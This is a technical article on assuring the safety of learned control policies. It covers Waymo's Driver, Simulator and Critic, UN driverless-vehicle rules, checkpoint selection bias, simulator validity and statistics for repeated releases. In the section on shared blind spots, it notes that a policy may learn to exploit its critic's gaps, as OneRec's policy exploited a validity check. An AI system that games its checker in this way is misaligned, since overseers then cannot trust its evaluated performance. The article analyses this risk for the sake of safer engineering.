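The report also warns against random exploration by a system that is still connected to a dangerous process. BCOOLER explored on live equipment, but its task was to cool water, and it chose only among actions that satisfied its limits. The report suggests protections such as a simpler backup controller, as in the Simplex systems described earlier, and a supervisor that keeps the AI's output within a safe range. It cautions that if the supervisor's limits are very tight, the AI may do little more than imitate it.

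A successor that sets requirements, the TS 22440 series, is in preparation. BSI, the British standards body, says it is needed because existing general standards do not fully address safety-critical AI, which makes the technology hard for industries to adopt. The series will cover AI inside safety functions, conventional safety functions that protect against an AI system, and AI tools for developing safety functions. DIN, the German standards body, still lists Part 1, which contains the requirements, as a project in *Artificial intelligence*, and says that engineers should use it together with existing functional safety standards. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Part 3*, which will give examples, was a committee draft when voting on it closed on April 11, 2026.

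## Autonomous vehicles

The cooling policies at Google and Trane's sites could return control to an ordinary controller at any moment. A driverless car has no fallback that simple, because it has to keep driving or find somewhere to stop, and stopping in a freeway lane is itself a hazard. It also shares the road with people who react to what it does.

### Where reinforcement learning enters Waymo's cars

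Waymo runs driverless taxis in several US cities. In December 2025, Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* described three learned systems. The Driver plans the car's path, the Simulator generates traffic and sensor readings for practice, and the Critic scores the driving.

Reinforcement learning takes place in simulation. The simulated traffic has to respond to the car, because recorded traffic would move the same way even if the car braked or swerved.

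A second process starts with the fleet's records of driving on real roads. The Critic flags poor driving in these records, and Waymo generates better alternatives and trains the Driver on them. The Simulator and Critic then check whether the change worked, and Waymo decides whether to release the new version.

Waymo first trains networks that are too large to run in a car, then trains smaller "student" networks to imitate them. If a student made ten decisions a second and agreed with the larger network 99.9 percent of the time, their decisions would still differ 36 times an hour. Most of those differences might be harmless, but engineers need to test the student because it is the policy that drives the car.

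In Waymo's cars, a separate onboard layer checks every trajectory (the planned path and speed) before the car follows it. According to Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (August 2026), this layer compares each plan with physical limits and traffic laws and acts as "a hard backstop". It resembles the monitor in a Simplex system, but Simplex depends on a monitor simple enough to trust. Waymo describes its layer as "AI-based" and says it uses techniques such as reinforcement learning, so Waymo has to assure this layer as well as the Driver.

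Neither account explains what the car does when the layer rejects a plan, or reports how often that happens. They also omit the reward function and don't specify how much of the Driver's behaviour comes from reinforcement learning rather than from imitating recorded driving.

### End-to-end designs

Tesla, Wayve and Waabi are developing "end-to-end" driving systems, which the industry sometimes calls AV 2.0. In these systems, a neural network takes in raw sensor data and directly outputs steering commands, according to Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving*. The companies say their systems are capable of humanlike reasoning.

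Japan's delegation to the UN working group on automated driving set out the case for and against such designs in October 2026. According to a summary by GlobalAutoRegs, a website that collects vehicle regulation documents, the benefits are flexible responses to traffic and less need for expensive detailed maps. The concerns are that engineers struggle to see why the network made a decision, reproduce its behaviour and find the cause of an accident.

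Srikanth Thirumalai, who leads Waymo's onboard software, told Axios that "pure" end-to-end systems could not meet Waymo's safety bar at the scale it operates. Waymo has more driverless experience than its rivals, but it also has a commercial interest in the argument. Axios points out that the standards Waymo wants others to adopt favour a company with years of testing.

Both designs use end-to-end training, with corrections passing back through the whole network, but Waymo's network also produces an explicit description of the scene, including objects and road features, which other software can check. After a near miss, an engineer can use that description to see whether the car failed to detect a cyclist or misjudged the cyclist's speed. Developers of the other design could add a similar output or a separate check, so Waymo's objection applies mainly to systems with neither.

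Both designs also make it harder to limit what an update changes. When separate programs detected pedestrians and read traffic lights, engineers could change one without affecting the other. Waymo has moved to fewer, larger models because the separate programs became impossible to maintain. In a large shared network, an update meant to improve one skill can alter others, as Schaul and colleagues' work on policy churn showed.

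### How an unstable driving policy causes harm

A policy that wavers between two safe manoeuvres can be dangerous. Suppose a car travelling at 15 metres per second (54 km/h) is 37.5 metres behind a stopped van. It can safely change lanes, or stop by braking fairly gently at 3 m/s². If it prepares to change lanes and gives up after 1 second, it has 22.5 metres left and must brake at 5 m/s². If it gives up after 2 seconds, it has 7.5 metres left and would need to brake at 15 m/s², which is more than ordinary tyres can provide.

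Harsh braking endangers the people behind. Suppose two cars are travelling at 15 m/s, 20 metres apart, and the driver behind takes 1.5 seconds to react before braking at 6 m/s². That driver needs about 41 metres to stop. If the car in front brakes at 3 m/s², it travels 37.5 metres before stopping, and the driver behind has enough room. If it brakes at 8 m/s² for a hazard that isn't there, it stops in 14 metres and the car behind hits it.

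Waymo's Critic scores how smoothly the car turns and how comfortable its braking feels, so it should detect some of this behaviour. But a policy that has learned to avoid harsh braking may also brake too gently when a child runs into the road.

A new release of a driving policy can be safer in some situations and less safe in others, which is hard to notice from total collisions alone. For example, a policy trained to give way to pedestrians more often might hit fewer of them but also brake for people who are only standing near the kerb, causing more rear-end collisions. Total collisions could then fall, stay the same or rise, depending on how many people stand near kerbs in that city.

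### Waymo's twelve criteria for a release

*Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk* (Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues, 2025) sets out the criteria Waymo uses to judge a release candidate. According to Waymo's *Safe to Deploy*, the company applies them before it releases safety-relevant software updates, moves into new areas or introduces new vehicles.

| Criterion | What Waymo examines |
|---|---|
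| System safety | Hazards from malfunctions, design weaknesses and foreseeable misuse |
| Cybersecurity | How easily an attack could succeed, and how much harm it could do |
| Verification and validation | Whether the system has passed the checks for each requirement |
| Collision avoidance testing | Responses to conflicts that other road users start |
| Predicted collision risk | Expected collisions per million miles, by severity |
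| Impeded progress | Improper stops, slow driving and stranded cars |
| Rules of the road | Compliance with traffic law |
| Vulnerable road users | Behaviour near pedestrians, cyclists, scooter riders and motorcyclists |
| High severity | Situations that could cause serious injuries |
| Conservative severity estimates | The worst plausible result of each known bug |
| Risk management | Gaps between intended and expected behaviour |
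| Field safety | Problems in the cars already in service |

The paper gives no numerical targets. Favarò and colleagues argue that industry and regulators must first agree on which measures to use. Outsiders can therefore judge whether Waymo's measures are sensible, but not what results Waymo requires.

The criteria also cover only the finished release candidate, not the development work before it. They do not require developers to repeat a training run or to limit how far performance may fall between checkpoints.

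### Where uneven improvement should show

In the collision avoidance tests, Waymo compares the Driver with a behavioural benchmark, such as NIEON, a model of an unimpaired driver whose eyes are always on the conflict. A scenario counts for or against the Driver depending on whether the Driver does better or worse than the benchmark at avoiding a collision or reducing injury. Waymo then grades the scenarios in groups, and each group has its own minimum passing score.

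A group score can hide a regression, because better results in some scenarios can offset worse results in others. For example, a group might contain 100 scenarios in which another car cuts in, each scored +1 if the Driver does better than the benchmark, 0 if it does equally well and −1 if it does worse.

| | Better | Equal | Worse | Group score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current release | 30 | 60 | 10 | +20 |
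| Release candidate | 45 | 35 | 20 | +25 |

The candidate has a higher score, but it does worse than the benchmark in twice as many scenarios. The negative flip rate, which counts cases that the old version handled and the new one doesn't, would reveal the change. These tests also cover only conflicts that other road users start, so another criterion is needed to detect danger that the car itself creates by wavering or braking for no reason.

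Predicted collision risk is the most likely place. Waymo combines real collisions and near misses with simulations of how such events might have turned out differently. It compares the predicted rate with that of human drivers, and also with those of its own earlier releases. Reviewers look at particular types of interaction too, which matters in a case like this one, with invented rates per million miles:

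| Type of collision | Current release | Release candidate |
|---|---|---|
| Rear-end | 1.2 | 0.7 |
| At junctions | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| With pedestrians and cyclists | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Total | 2.0 | 1.6 |

The total falls by a fifth while collisions with pedestrians and cyclists rise by half. The separate criterion for vulnerable road users gives reviewers another chance to notice that increase.

Road testing alone could not establish such a rise before release. Even if Waymo knew the old policy's rate exactly, the candidate policy would have to drive about 140 million miles for an 80 percent chance of detecting an increase from 0.2 to 0.3 per million miles at the 5 percent significance level. Waymo's Critic reviews tens of billions of simulated miles, enough to make chance variation small. The accuracy of the result then depends on whether simulated pedestrians behave like real ones.

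Favarò and colleagues say that reviewers also link changes in predicted collisions to known engineering work. This is straightforward if the rate rose after someone changed how the car approaches junctions, but harder after retraining a large network, because the rise may not come from any particular change.

Waymo also gives reviewers a "hillclimbing report" of measures that compare each release with the previous one. The report informs the decision but isn't one of the twelve formal criteria. No criterion automatically outranks the others, so a regression in one does not necessarily stop a release, although a single event has blocked a deployment in the past.

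### Who approves a release, and on what terms

The specialist responsible for each method reports to a steering committee of senior leaders, which makes a recommendation to Waymo's Safety Board. The board approves the targets before each evaluation, so nobody should be able to lower them after seeing the results.

The board also decides how to introduce the release. It can exclude conditions such as dense fog, start with part of the fleet, limit total mileage or favour cities where the cars have already driven extensively. If a release had an undetected fault that caused a serious crash every 5 million miles on average, a limit of 500,000 miles would keep the chance of such a crash to about 10 percent while Waymo watched for warning signs.

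To counter confirmation bias, Waymo has a team of safety experts who did not develop or carry out the evaluation methods write its safety case, and another internal reviewer checks it for bias. AMLAS-RL goes further in one respect by keeping the verification tests secret from developers. Everyone in Waymo's process works for Waymo, so the process does not answer Leveson's objection that reviewers may share the authors' bias.

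### Three standards for road vehicles

ISO 26262, the older standard for vehicle electronics, covers malfunctions such as a computer crash. ISO 21448, on the "safety of the intended functionality", covers hazards that arise when nothing has broken. For example, a camera may work while the software fails to recognise an overturned lorry. Engineers sort driving situations by whether they are known and whether they are hazardous, then try to shrink both the known and unknown hazardous groups. A policy that keeps switching between manoeuvres falls under ISO 21448, because the computer is running it as designed.

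UL 4600 sets out what a safety case for an autonomous product should address, including how the developer will monitor the safety case's claims once the product is in use. It does not prescribe particular tests or a pass mark. ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, adapts ideas from ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 to AI in road vehicles and covers data, training, testing and monitoring. It is a publicly available specification, which ISO can issue faster than a full standard.

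### The UN rules of June 2026

On June 24, 2026, a UN forum in Geneva adopted the first global rules for vehicles that drive themselves without supervision. The rules are in two instruments with matching requirements because countries belong to different treaties. UN Regulation 185 will bind the countries that apply it, including EU members, Japan and South Korea, which will recognise one another's approvals (Inside Global Tech, *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems*, 2026). Global Technical Regulation 26 is a template for a wider group that includes the United States, China and Canada, and each country decides whether to write it into national law.

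Regulation 185 has not yet taken effect. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* said in June that the rules would enter into force in about a month, but the official notice from the United Nations (2026) is dated July 30 and gives countries six months to object. The regulation will therefore enter into force at the end of January 2027 unless more than a fifth of the treaty's parties object. According to CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars*, the treaty has 62 parties, so blocking the regulation would take at least 13 objections. More than half of the parties voted in June, all in favour.

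The rules require several kinds of evidence, which Gardner (2026), a lawyer at the British firm Shoosmiths, summarizes:

- a safety management system, meaning company-wide processes for finding and controlling risks throughout the system's life
- a safety case showing that the system drives at least as safely as a competent and careful human
- results from simulation, test tracks and real roads
- monitoring after release, with reports of safety-related incidents and failures.

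Manufacturers must also show that their test environments are credible. A June 2026 proposal, listed in GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal to amend WP.29/2026/139* (2026), would require them to document the scope and limits of each set of simulation tools. This addresses the risk that a policy passes only because the simulator leaves something out.

Japan's co-chair of the drafting group said the rules rely more on safety management, safety cases and monitoring than on strict tests with pass marks (GlobalAutoRegs, *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft*). The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), which represents car makers and technology companies in the US, supported the rules but objected to several parts of the January draft. There is no agreed way to measure a "competent and careful" driver. The draft required an independent review of the safety case without saying whether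 the reviewer could work for the manufacturer. The Alliance doubted that any country had the technical capacity to assess safety cases in the depth proposed, a concern similar to Leveson's about finding enough qualified reviewers.

The Alliance has an interest in lighter rules, but regulators have also found gaps. In September 2026, Britain's delegation listed requirements in Regulation 185 that had no assessment instructions, and assessment instructions that matched no requirement.

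In the United States, where Waymo operates, the rules are not binding. The national road safety regulator is revising its voluntary guidance, and the public can comment until July 2027. China has published a mandatory standard, which will apply to new types of vehicle from July 2027 and to all types a year later.

### When the model changes

Car makers don't normally let a safety-critical policy keep learning on the road. According to a document summarized by GlobalAutoRegs, retraining produces a new version, which must be validated, verified and assessed again before a controlled update under UN Regulation 156. The policy in a regulated car therefore doesn't change between updates, unlike BCOOLER's, which changed every day.

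Frequent retraining makes repeated assessment expensive. In October 2026, the Netherlands proposed that authorities examine how a company manages data, develops and tests models, and controls changes, so that they would not need to approve every model update. A sound process can still produce a bad version, so authorities would need to check that the process includes regression tests for each update and that a failed test can stop a release.

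The Alliance warned that the safety case requirements could slow companies that improve their systems continuously, and asked that small changes to the operating domain not require full recertification.

A bad policy update can affect every car that receives it, whereas a human driver's bad habit endangers only the people around one car. The European Commission has proposed requiring an emergency recovery plan for fleet-wide failures. For a bad update, the plan might include restoring the previous version, as a recommender company would, but the cars may first have to get off the road safely.

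Regulators are also looking for warning signs that appear sooner than crashes. The Commission presented tests of simple measures on a research dataset of 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. One measure, the distance to the vehicle ahead, had an area under the curve of 0.883 for telling crashes from normal driving, which means it would rank a randomly chosen crash as more dangerous than a randomly chosen stretch of normal driving about 88 percent of the time. The measure is useful for spotting a change across millions of miles, but most individual alarms would be false because crashes are so rare.

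### Waymo's record on the road

*Fortune*'s *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans…* (2026) reports Waymo's analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles through June 2026. In that analysis, Waymo's cars were involved in 82 percent fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers.

Waymo carried out the comparison itself, and the result depends on which human drivers count as comparable. But the difference is large enough that even if the human rate were half of Waymo's estimate, the cars would still have had 64 percent fewer injury crashes. This is strong evidence that Waymo's methods, taken together, have produced cars that injure fewer people than human drivers do on the roads where they operate.

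The record is much weaker evidence about any single release, because it combines many versions of the software. If one bad release drove 10 million of the 270 million miles and had as many injury crashes per mile as human drivers, while the other releases had 83 percent fewer, the combined reduction would still be 80 percent.

Some serious mistakes don't appear in crash figures. On November 11, 2026, California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways. *Fortune* reports that several had entered a construction closure, and one had tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo says there were no collisions or injuries. It then paused driverless freeway rides nationwide, for the second time that year, but kept carrying passengers on city streets.

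Favarò and colleagues had used the move onto freeways as an example of an expansion that needs extra reviews of the company's readiness. If the tests before release lacked closures like this one, better test scenarios would help. If the cars passed in simulation and then failed on the road, a better simulator would help. If Waymo knew about the weakness and judged the risk acceptable, stricter targets would help.

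By November 30, Waymo had issued two safety recalls, one of which had no fix yet, according to *Carscoops*' *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (2026). Until a fix exists, an operator has to manage the risk in other ways, such as limiting where the cars drive.

These events show weaknesses in the released system, but they are not evidence against reinforcement learning in particular. An outdated map, a traffic cone the sensors missed, or a hand-written rule could also send a car into a closed lane.

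### When driver, simulator and critic share a blind spot

Waymo builds the Driver, Simulator and Critic from the same foundation model, a large network that it adapts to each task. The company presents this as a strength because improving the shared model can benefit all three. Waymo also acknowledges that without a discerning Critic, the Driver risks "grading its own homework".

The criticism is that a mistake in the shared model could affect both the driving and the checking, which safety engineers call a common-cause failure. For example, if the model does not recognise a child on a sledge as a person, the Driver may not slow down, the Simulator may never generate such a child, and the Critic may not flag the error.

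Even a small overlap between the blind spots of the Driver and the Critic can make undetected mistakes much more common. Suppose the Driver makes a dangerous mistake in 1 of every 1,000 difficult situations, and the Critic misses 1 percent of those mistakes. If the Critic's errors are unrelated to the Driver's, an undetected mistake occurs once in 100,000 situations. If a tenth of the Driver's mistakes come from a blind spot that the Critic shares, the Critic misses all of those and 1 percent of the rest, or 10.9 percent in total. An undetected mistake then occurs about once in 9,200 situations, roughly 11 times as often.

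Reinforcement learning can increase the overlap. Training reduces the mistakes that the Critic penalizes but not the others, so a growing share of the remaining mistakes are ones the Critic can't detect. The Driver may even learn to exploit the Critic's failure to detect them, as OneRec's policy exploited its validity check.

Waymo calls its onboard validation layer separate, but the layer may not be fully independent of the foundation model. Waymo's 2025 account lists "signals for trajectory validation" among the model's outputs. If the layer relies on the model's description of the scene and that description leaves out a child, the layer could approve a path that hits the child. A layer that used lidar, which measures distances with laser light, to detect any solid object in the way could stop the car without recognising what the object was.

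Some of Waymo's evidence does not depend on the shared model. Waymo learns of real collisions whether or not the Critic would have flagged them, and riders and local residents report bad driving. The low rate of injury crashes suggests that shared blind spots have not often led to injuries so far. This rate is weaker evidence about mistakes that rarely end in a crash, such as entering a closed road, and about situations the cars have not yet encountered.

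Waymo could estimate what share of dangerous mistakes the Critic misses by having people review a random sample of drives without seeing its scores. If they found 50 dangerous mistakes and the Critic had flagged 40 of them, it would be missing about 20 percent. The sample has to be random because reviewers who see only the drives the Critic selects will never see what it missed. Neither of Waymo's accounts gives such a figure.

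Tests by outsiders could also help. The draft UN rules allowed national authorities to run their own confirmatory tests, and independent researchers have proposed testing cars as black boxes. Testing a real car on a track with a dummy on a sledge would reveal the mistake in the example, but only if the testers thought to include a sledge.

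## Where the views conflict: training history, simulators and repeated updates

Operators in all three industries choose one version of a policy from many, test it partly in simulation or on recorded data, and later replace it. People who trust different kinds of evidence disagree about each step.

### The best of twenty checkpoints

Testers argue that training history stops mattering once a policy is frozen, because two policies with identical parameters behave identically. Supporters of safe learning steps can reply that history affects which version the engineer froze and how much to trust its test score.

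Suppose an engineer saves 20 checkpoints of the tank's policy and gives each one 100 simulated cold starts. All 20 truly succeed 60 percent of the time. By chance, their scores vary with a standard deviation of

√(0.6 × 0.4 / 100) = 4.9 percentage points

The highest of 20 such scores is on average about 1.87 standard deviations above the true rate. The top-scoring checkpoint will therefore score about 69 percent, although it is no better than the others.

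*Valuing Winners* (2026), a paper on randomized experiments, distinguishes two forms of this "winner's curse": the gap between the winner's score and its own true average, and the gap between that score and the true average of the best option available. Both are 9 points here because all the checkpoints are equally good. If they weren't, the engineer might also have picked one that wasn't the best.

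To correct the score, the engineer freezes the chosen checkpoint and runs new trials that played no part in choosing it. The luck in the earlier trials doesn't carry over, so the expected score is 60 percent. But if the engineer dislikes the new score and tries the runner-up on the same trials, those trials also become part of the selection.

*From Checkpoint Variation to Selection Gains in Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) measures the bias by splitting the test items in half, selecting a checkpoint using one half, and scoring that checkpoint on both. A larger gain on the half used for selection shows that selection inflated the score.

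Larger tests reduce the bias but don't remove it. With 500 trials per checkpoint, the best of the 20 would still score about 64 percent. *What Broke & Why* (2026), which draws practical lessons from training language models, recommends at least 500 samples for choosing a checkpoint. With 500 samples, the margin of error is 4.4 points either way, compared with 16.3 points for 36 samples.

Fresh trials correct the score, but they don't help the engineer find a better policy. Training history is useful for that. Echevarrieta and colleagues trained PPO 30 times on each of seven simulated tasks and measured how far each run had slipped from its best policy:

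degradation = (best return − current return) / (best return − the lower of the current and average returns)

The five tank checkpoints described at the beginning had returns of −20, −6, −3, −11 and −4. The fourth return is 8 below the best so far and is also below the average so far (−10), so degradation is 8/8 = 1, the maximum. The fifth return is 1 below the best, and the average is now 5.8 below the best, so degradation is 1/5.8 = 0.17.

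Echevarrieta and colleagues then compared the last policy with one chosen by separate validation runs. Leaving out ties, the validated policy was better in 66 percent of cases when degradation was below 0.25, in 95 percent when it was between 0.25 and 0.75, and in every case above that. Validation took only five episodes per check and about a fifth more computation. Choosing a policy by its returns during training worked much less well. Engineers therefore have more reason to select a checkpoint when a run is unstable, and they then need new trials to measure its performance.

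### What repeated training runs reveal

Instability also means the operator may not be able to get such a good policy again. Chan and colleagues addressed this in 2019 by measuring reliability within a training run, between runs of the same algorithm, and between repeated trials of one fixed policy. In each case, they calculated the spread of results and the average of the worst ones.

Researchers trained five algorithms 30 times on each of several simulated robot tasks. SAC (soft actor-critic) and TD3 had the best median performance, but their finished policies did relatively poorly on every measure of reliability. SAC had been steadier than TD3 during training. Reliability during training did not necessarily carry over to the finished policy, which supports the testers' view that nobody should infer a policy's consistency from a smooth training curve.

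Comparisons based on few runs can be badly wrong. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021) trained each of several algorithms 100 times on 26 Atari games, then checked what smaller samples of those runs would have shown. They found that a reliable median score needed closer to 50 or 100 runs, while most published results on this benchmark came from three or five.

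Agarwal and colleagues also found the selection effect in published work. The published result for an algorithm called CURL was its best score from ten evaluations during training. When they scored an older algorithm the same way, it did far better.

Later work has extended these findings. *Beyond Rewards in Reinforcement Learning for Cyber Defence* (2026) still builds on the 2019 measures. In *CRAX*, Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues (2026) trained seven safe learning algorithms and ordinary PPO 20 times on each of eight tasks. With two runs, the margin of error was about 90 percent of the average score. It fell to 40 percent with three runs and 22 percent with five. On two tasks, the first three runs happened to agree so closely that the margin was smaller than with all 20, which would have falsely reassured an engineer who stopped at three.

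Training runs are only one source of variation. *Memory or a Clock?* (2026) separates differences between training runs from differences between test maps and from chance during evaluation, because estimating their effects more precisely requires more training runs, more maps and more evaluation attempts, respectively. *From 12 to 200 Demonstrations* (2026) tested policies trained by imitation on a real robot arm. One policy succeeded in 7 of 10 attempts, but in only 2 of 10 when the researchers retested it six days later. Chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about 7 percent of the time, so it is unclear whether the arm or its surroundings had changed. More attempts with the same policy could settle that question, but more training runs could not.

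The share of training runs that produce a good policy affects the chance that a policy that passes a test is good. Testers may consider this share irrelevant because an operator releases a single policy, not an algorithm. But suppose a test passes 90 percent of good policies and 5 percent of bad ones. A policy that passes is then more likely to be good if most training runs produce good policies than if few do.

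| Share of training runs that give a good policy | Chance that a policy that passes is good |
|---|---|
| 9 in 10 | 99.4% |
| 5 in 10 | 94.7% |
| 1 in 10 | 66.7% |

A stricter test can make up for a poor training process. If the test passed only 0.1 percent of bad policies, the chance in the last row would rise to 99 percent. An unstable training history is therefore a reason to test a frozen policy more strictly rather than to reject it.

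Some engineers plan to train several policies and keep the best. Agarwal and colleagues point out that this is a new procedure, and that measuring its reliability requires repeating all of it. They also found that fixing the random seeds did not reproduce results on graphics processors, so an operator who loses a policy's parameters may be unable to recreate the policy.

A direct test of the dispute would compare frozen policies that had the same score on the same fresh trials, half from steady training runs and half from unstable ones. If both groups failed equally often over a much longer test, the testers would be right. Chan and colleagues came close to this, but they ranked algorithms rather than matching individual policies.

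### The same policies in simulation and in reality

Supporters of simulation argue that nobody could drive enough real miles to measure a rare failure. Critics can point to the delivery robot that stayed within its limit in one set of simulations but not in reality. The best evidence comes from studies that run the same policies both in simulation and in the real world.

Khor and Weng (2025), in *Post-Convergence Sim-to-Real Policy Transfer*, used reinforcement learning to train a humanoid robot to walk. They took 13 checkpoints from the stage at which the reward had roughly levelled off, then ranked them by their performance on the real robot as it stepped in place. They compared rankings with Spearman's coefficient, which is 1 for identical orders, 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for reversed ones:

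ρ = 1 − 6 × Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

where d is the difference between a policy's two ranks and n is the number of policies. The ranking by training reward had a negative correlation with the real one. Tests in a second simulator did slightly better, but stayed below 0.25. An engineer who chose the checkpoint with the highest training reward would have done no better than by picking at random.

Five other checkpoints walked over foam pads, baseballs and frisbees. The simulator's ranking matched the real-world results perfectly when the reward combined several aspects of walking, but the correlation was −0.3 when the reward measured only stability. With five policies, a random order would match perfectly 1 time in 120, so the first result is probably not luck. However, the simulator's agreement with real-world results on one measure doesn't justify relying on it for another.

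Khor and Weng propose ranking policies by a more cautious score, an average that gives more weight to simulated states with poor rewards, up to a chosen limit. At the best of several settings, this raised the correlation for the 13 checkpoints to 0.55. They also claim to prove that the cautious score ranks policies at least as well as the ordinary one. However, the proof shows only that one error has a lower upper bound than another, and it does not follow that the error itself is smaller.

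Rawat describes how Meta used reinforcement learning to tune about two dozen parameters in its existing rule for bidding on advertising space. Engineers used a simulator to choose a checkpoint, which beat the existing rule there by more than 0.5 percent. In two live tests, each covering about 50 billion displayed adverts, the gains were 0.17 and 0.16 percent. The selection effect (a lucky choice of checkpoint), an inaccurate simulator or a difference between the two measures of performance could each explain the smaller gains.

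Studies of robot arms report closer agreement between simulated and real results, mostly for policies that learned from demonstrations. In *DREAM* (2026), a simulated reconstruction of the workspace ranked three policies correctly on two tasks but underestimated their success rates. *Interactive World Simulator for Robot Policy Training and Evaluation* (2026) used a learned simulator and found strong correlations on four tasks, though the simulated scores were slightly too high on three.

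Results also depend on the simulator. *PolaRiS* (2025) reported strong agreement across six pairs of real and simulated environments. *SimFoundry* (2026) tested one set of real-world policies in both simulators and reported an average correlation of 0.91 for its own, more than 0.59 higher than for PolaRiS. The correlation for PolaRiS improves if engineers first train the policies briefly on its simulated data, but an assessor would then need to check that the policy under test is still the release candidate.

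### How to judge a simulator

*A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (2026) compares three measures of agreement between simulated and real scores. Pearson's correlation measures how closely the scores follow a straight line, but it is unstable when the policies are about equally good. Spearman's coefficient measures only how well the two rankings of the policies agree. Mean maximum rank violation also accounts for how much the misranked policies differ in real score. For each policy, it takes the largest real difference between that policy and any other that the simulator ranks in the wrong order relative to it, then averages these differences over all policies.

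None of the three shows whether the simulated success rates are right, as an invented example makes clear.

| | Real system | Simulator 1 | Simulator 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy A | 62% | 92% | 60% |
| Policy B | 60% | 90% | 63% |
| Policy C | 40% | 70% | 41% |
| Pearson's correlation | | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| Spearman's coefficient | | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| Mean maximum rank violation | | 0 points | 1.3 points |

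Simulator 1 is better on every measure, and an engineer choosing between these policies should use it. But if release required 85 percent success, an engineer relying on Simulator 1 would approve two policies that fail nearly 40 percent of the time. With Simulator 2, the engineer would correctly reject all three.

Pairing real and simulated trials can correct this kind of error. Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, use a small number of trials run under matching conditions in both:

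estimate = average of the simulated scores + average of (real − simulated) over the paired trials

Suppose a policy succeeds in 80 percent of 1,000 simulated trials. In 60 trials run both in simulation and in reality, it succeeds 78 percent of the time in simulation and 65 percent in reality. The method subtracts this 13-point gap from 80 percent to estimate a real success rate of 67 percent. Its confidence interval is valid no matter how poor the simulator is.

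A poor simulator makes that interval wide. If real and simulated scores both have variance σ² and their correlation is ρ, the correction for each pair has a variance of 2σ²(1 − ρ). This is smaller than σ², the variance of a real score alone, only if ρ is above 0.5. Badithela and colleagues tested the method on a robot arm that picked up about 120 different objects. It reduced the number of real trials needed by more than 20 percent when the correlations were 0.72 and 0.59, but did not reduce it when the correlation was about −0.05.

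The last two figures come from the same policy, robot and simulator, and differ only in that one excludes the hardest of the four starting positions. The simulator correctly showed that this position was harder than the rest, but it could not predict the smaller differences among the other three. A simulator's credibility therefore depends on the range of conditions tested as well as on the equipment.

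The paired trials provide only weak evidence about rare failures. Sixty real trials without a failure rule out only failure rates above about 5 percent. If the simulator gives a rate of 1 in a million, those trials can't show whether the true rate is that low or as high as 1 in 100. Engineers can strengthen the argument by checking each cause of error separately. *Sim2Real-AD* (2026) lists several for cars, including control delays, the steering ratio and the grip between tyres and road. Engineers also need to know how far conditions can differ from those assumed before a conclusion fails, as DEPLOY-RL's tests under changed conditions showed.

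The dispute can only be settled separately for each simulator and each claim. Before testing, the operator and the assessor would agree on the conditions, the number of paired trials and the largest acceptable difference. Much of the evidence from robots supports using simulators to compare policies, although the walking experiments are a clear exception. The evidence for using simulators to establish a very low failure rate is far weaker.

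### Fifty releases

Car regulators treat a retrained policy as a new version that must be reassessed, while the cooling policy in the two commercial buildings changed every day. Medical regulators have faced the same choice. *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device* (2019) argues that locking an algorithm after approval gives up its ability to learn from new data.

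Approving a series of updates allows errors to accumulate. Suppose an operator releases a new tank policy every week, and each week there is an independent 5 percent chance that the release is harmful and the operator wrongly approves it. Over 50 releases, the chance of at least one such approval is

1 − 0.95⁵⁰ = 92 percent

The 5 percent here is the weekly chance of deploying a harmful release, not the test's error rate. If the test passes 5 percent of harmful releases and one proposed release in five is harmful, the weekly chance is 1 percent, and the chance of deploying at least one harmful release over 50 releases is 39 percent. More reliable training would reduce these chances further by producing fewer harmful candidates.

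Quality can also slip without any single serious mistake. Small differences take a lot of testing to detect, so an operator might accept any release that is at most half a percentage point worse than the last. After 50 releases, a success rate of 95 percent could have fallen to 70 percent even though every release passed. Medical statisticians call this "bio-creep". In the paper's simulations, it occurred regularly under approval rules that did not control the overall error rate. Rules that did control it limited the decline and still approved most of the beneficial changes.

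Comparing each release with a fixed standard as well as with its predecessor prevents this slow decline. Waymo compares each release with human drivers, which can serve that purpose.

### Keeping the total error small

The simplest way to limit the total error is to make every test stricter. To keep the chance of any harmful approval in 50 releases below 5 percent, the operator can give each test at most a 0.1 percent chance of passing a harmful release. Ruling out a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 then takes 6,905 failure-free trials instead of 2,995. Good policies will also fail the longer test more often. A policy that overheats the water on 1 day in 10,000 would fail it about half the time, compared with 26 percent for the shorter test.

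An operator who doesn't know how many releases there will be can allow release number k an error of

0.05 / (k(k + 1))

These amounts never add up to more than 5 percent, however many releases follow. The fiftieth test would need about 10,800 failure-free trials. The operator also needs new trials for each release, because developers may have learned from the old ones.

A related problem arises within a single test. Engineers like to check results as they arrive and stop the test when the results look good. Checking five times with an ordinary test at the 5 percent significance level raises the chance of a false positive to about 14 percent. A sequential test accounts for the repeated checks.

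Suppose the operator wants to rule out a policy that fails on 1 day in 100 or more, and hopes the true rate is 1 in 1,000. The evidence starts at 1. Each safe day multiplies it by 0.999/0.99, or about 1.009, and each failure multiplies it by 0.001/0.01, or 0.1. The operator approves the policy if the evidence reaches 20. A policy that fails on 1 day in 100 or more has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever being approved, however often the operator checks.

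If there are no failures, approval takes 332 days, compared with 299 for a fixed-length test. After one failure, the operator can continue and approve the policy once it has had 586 safe days, while a fixed-length test that allows no failures would end. Badithela and colleagues cite similar methods for comparing robot policies. These methods reduce the number of real trials and remain valid no matter when the tester stops.

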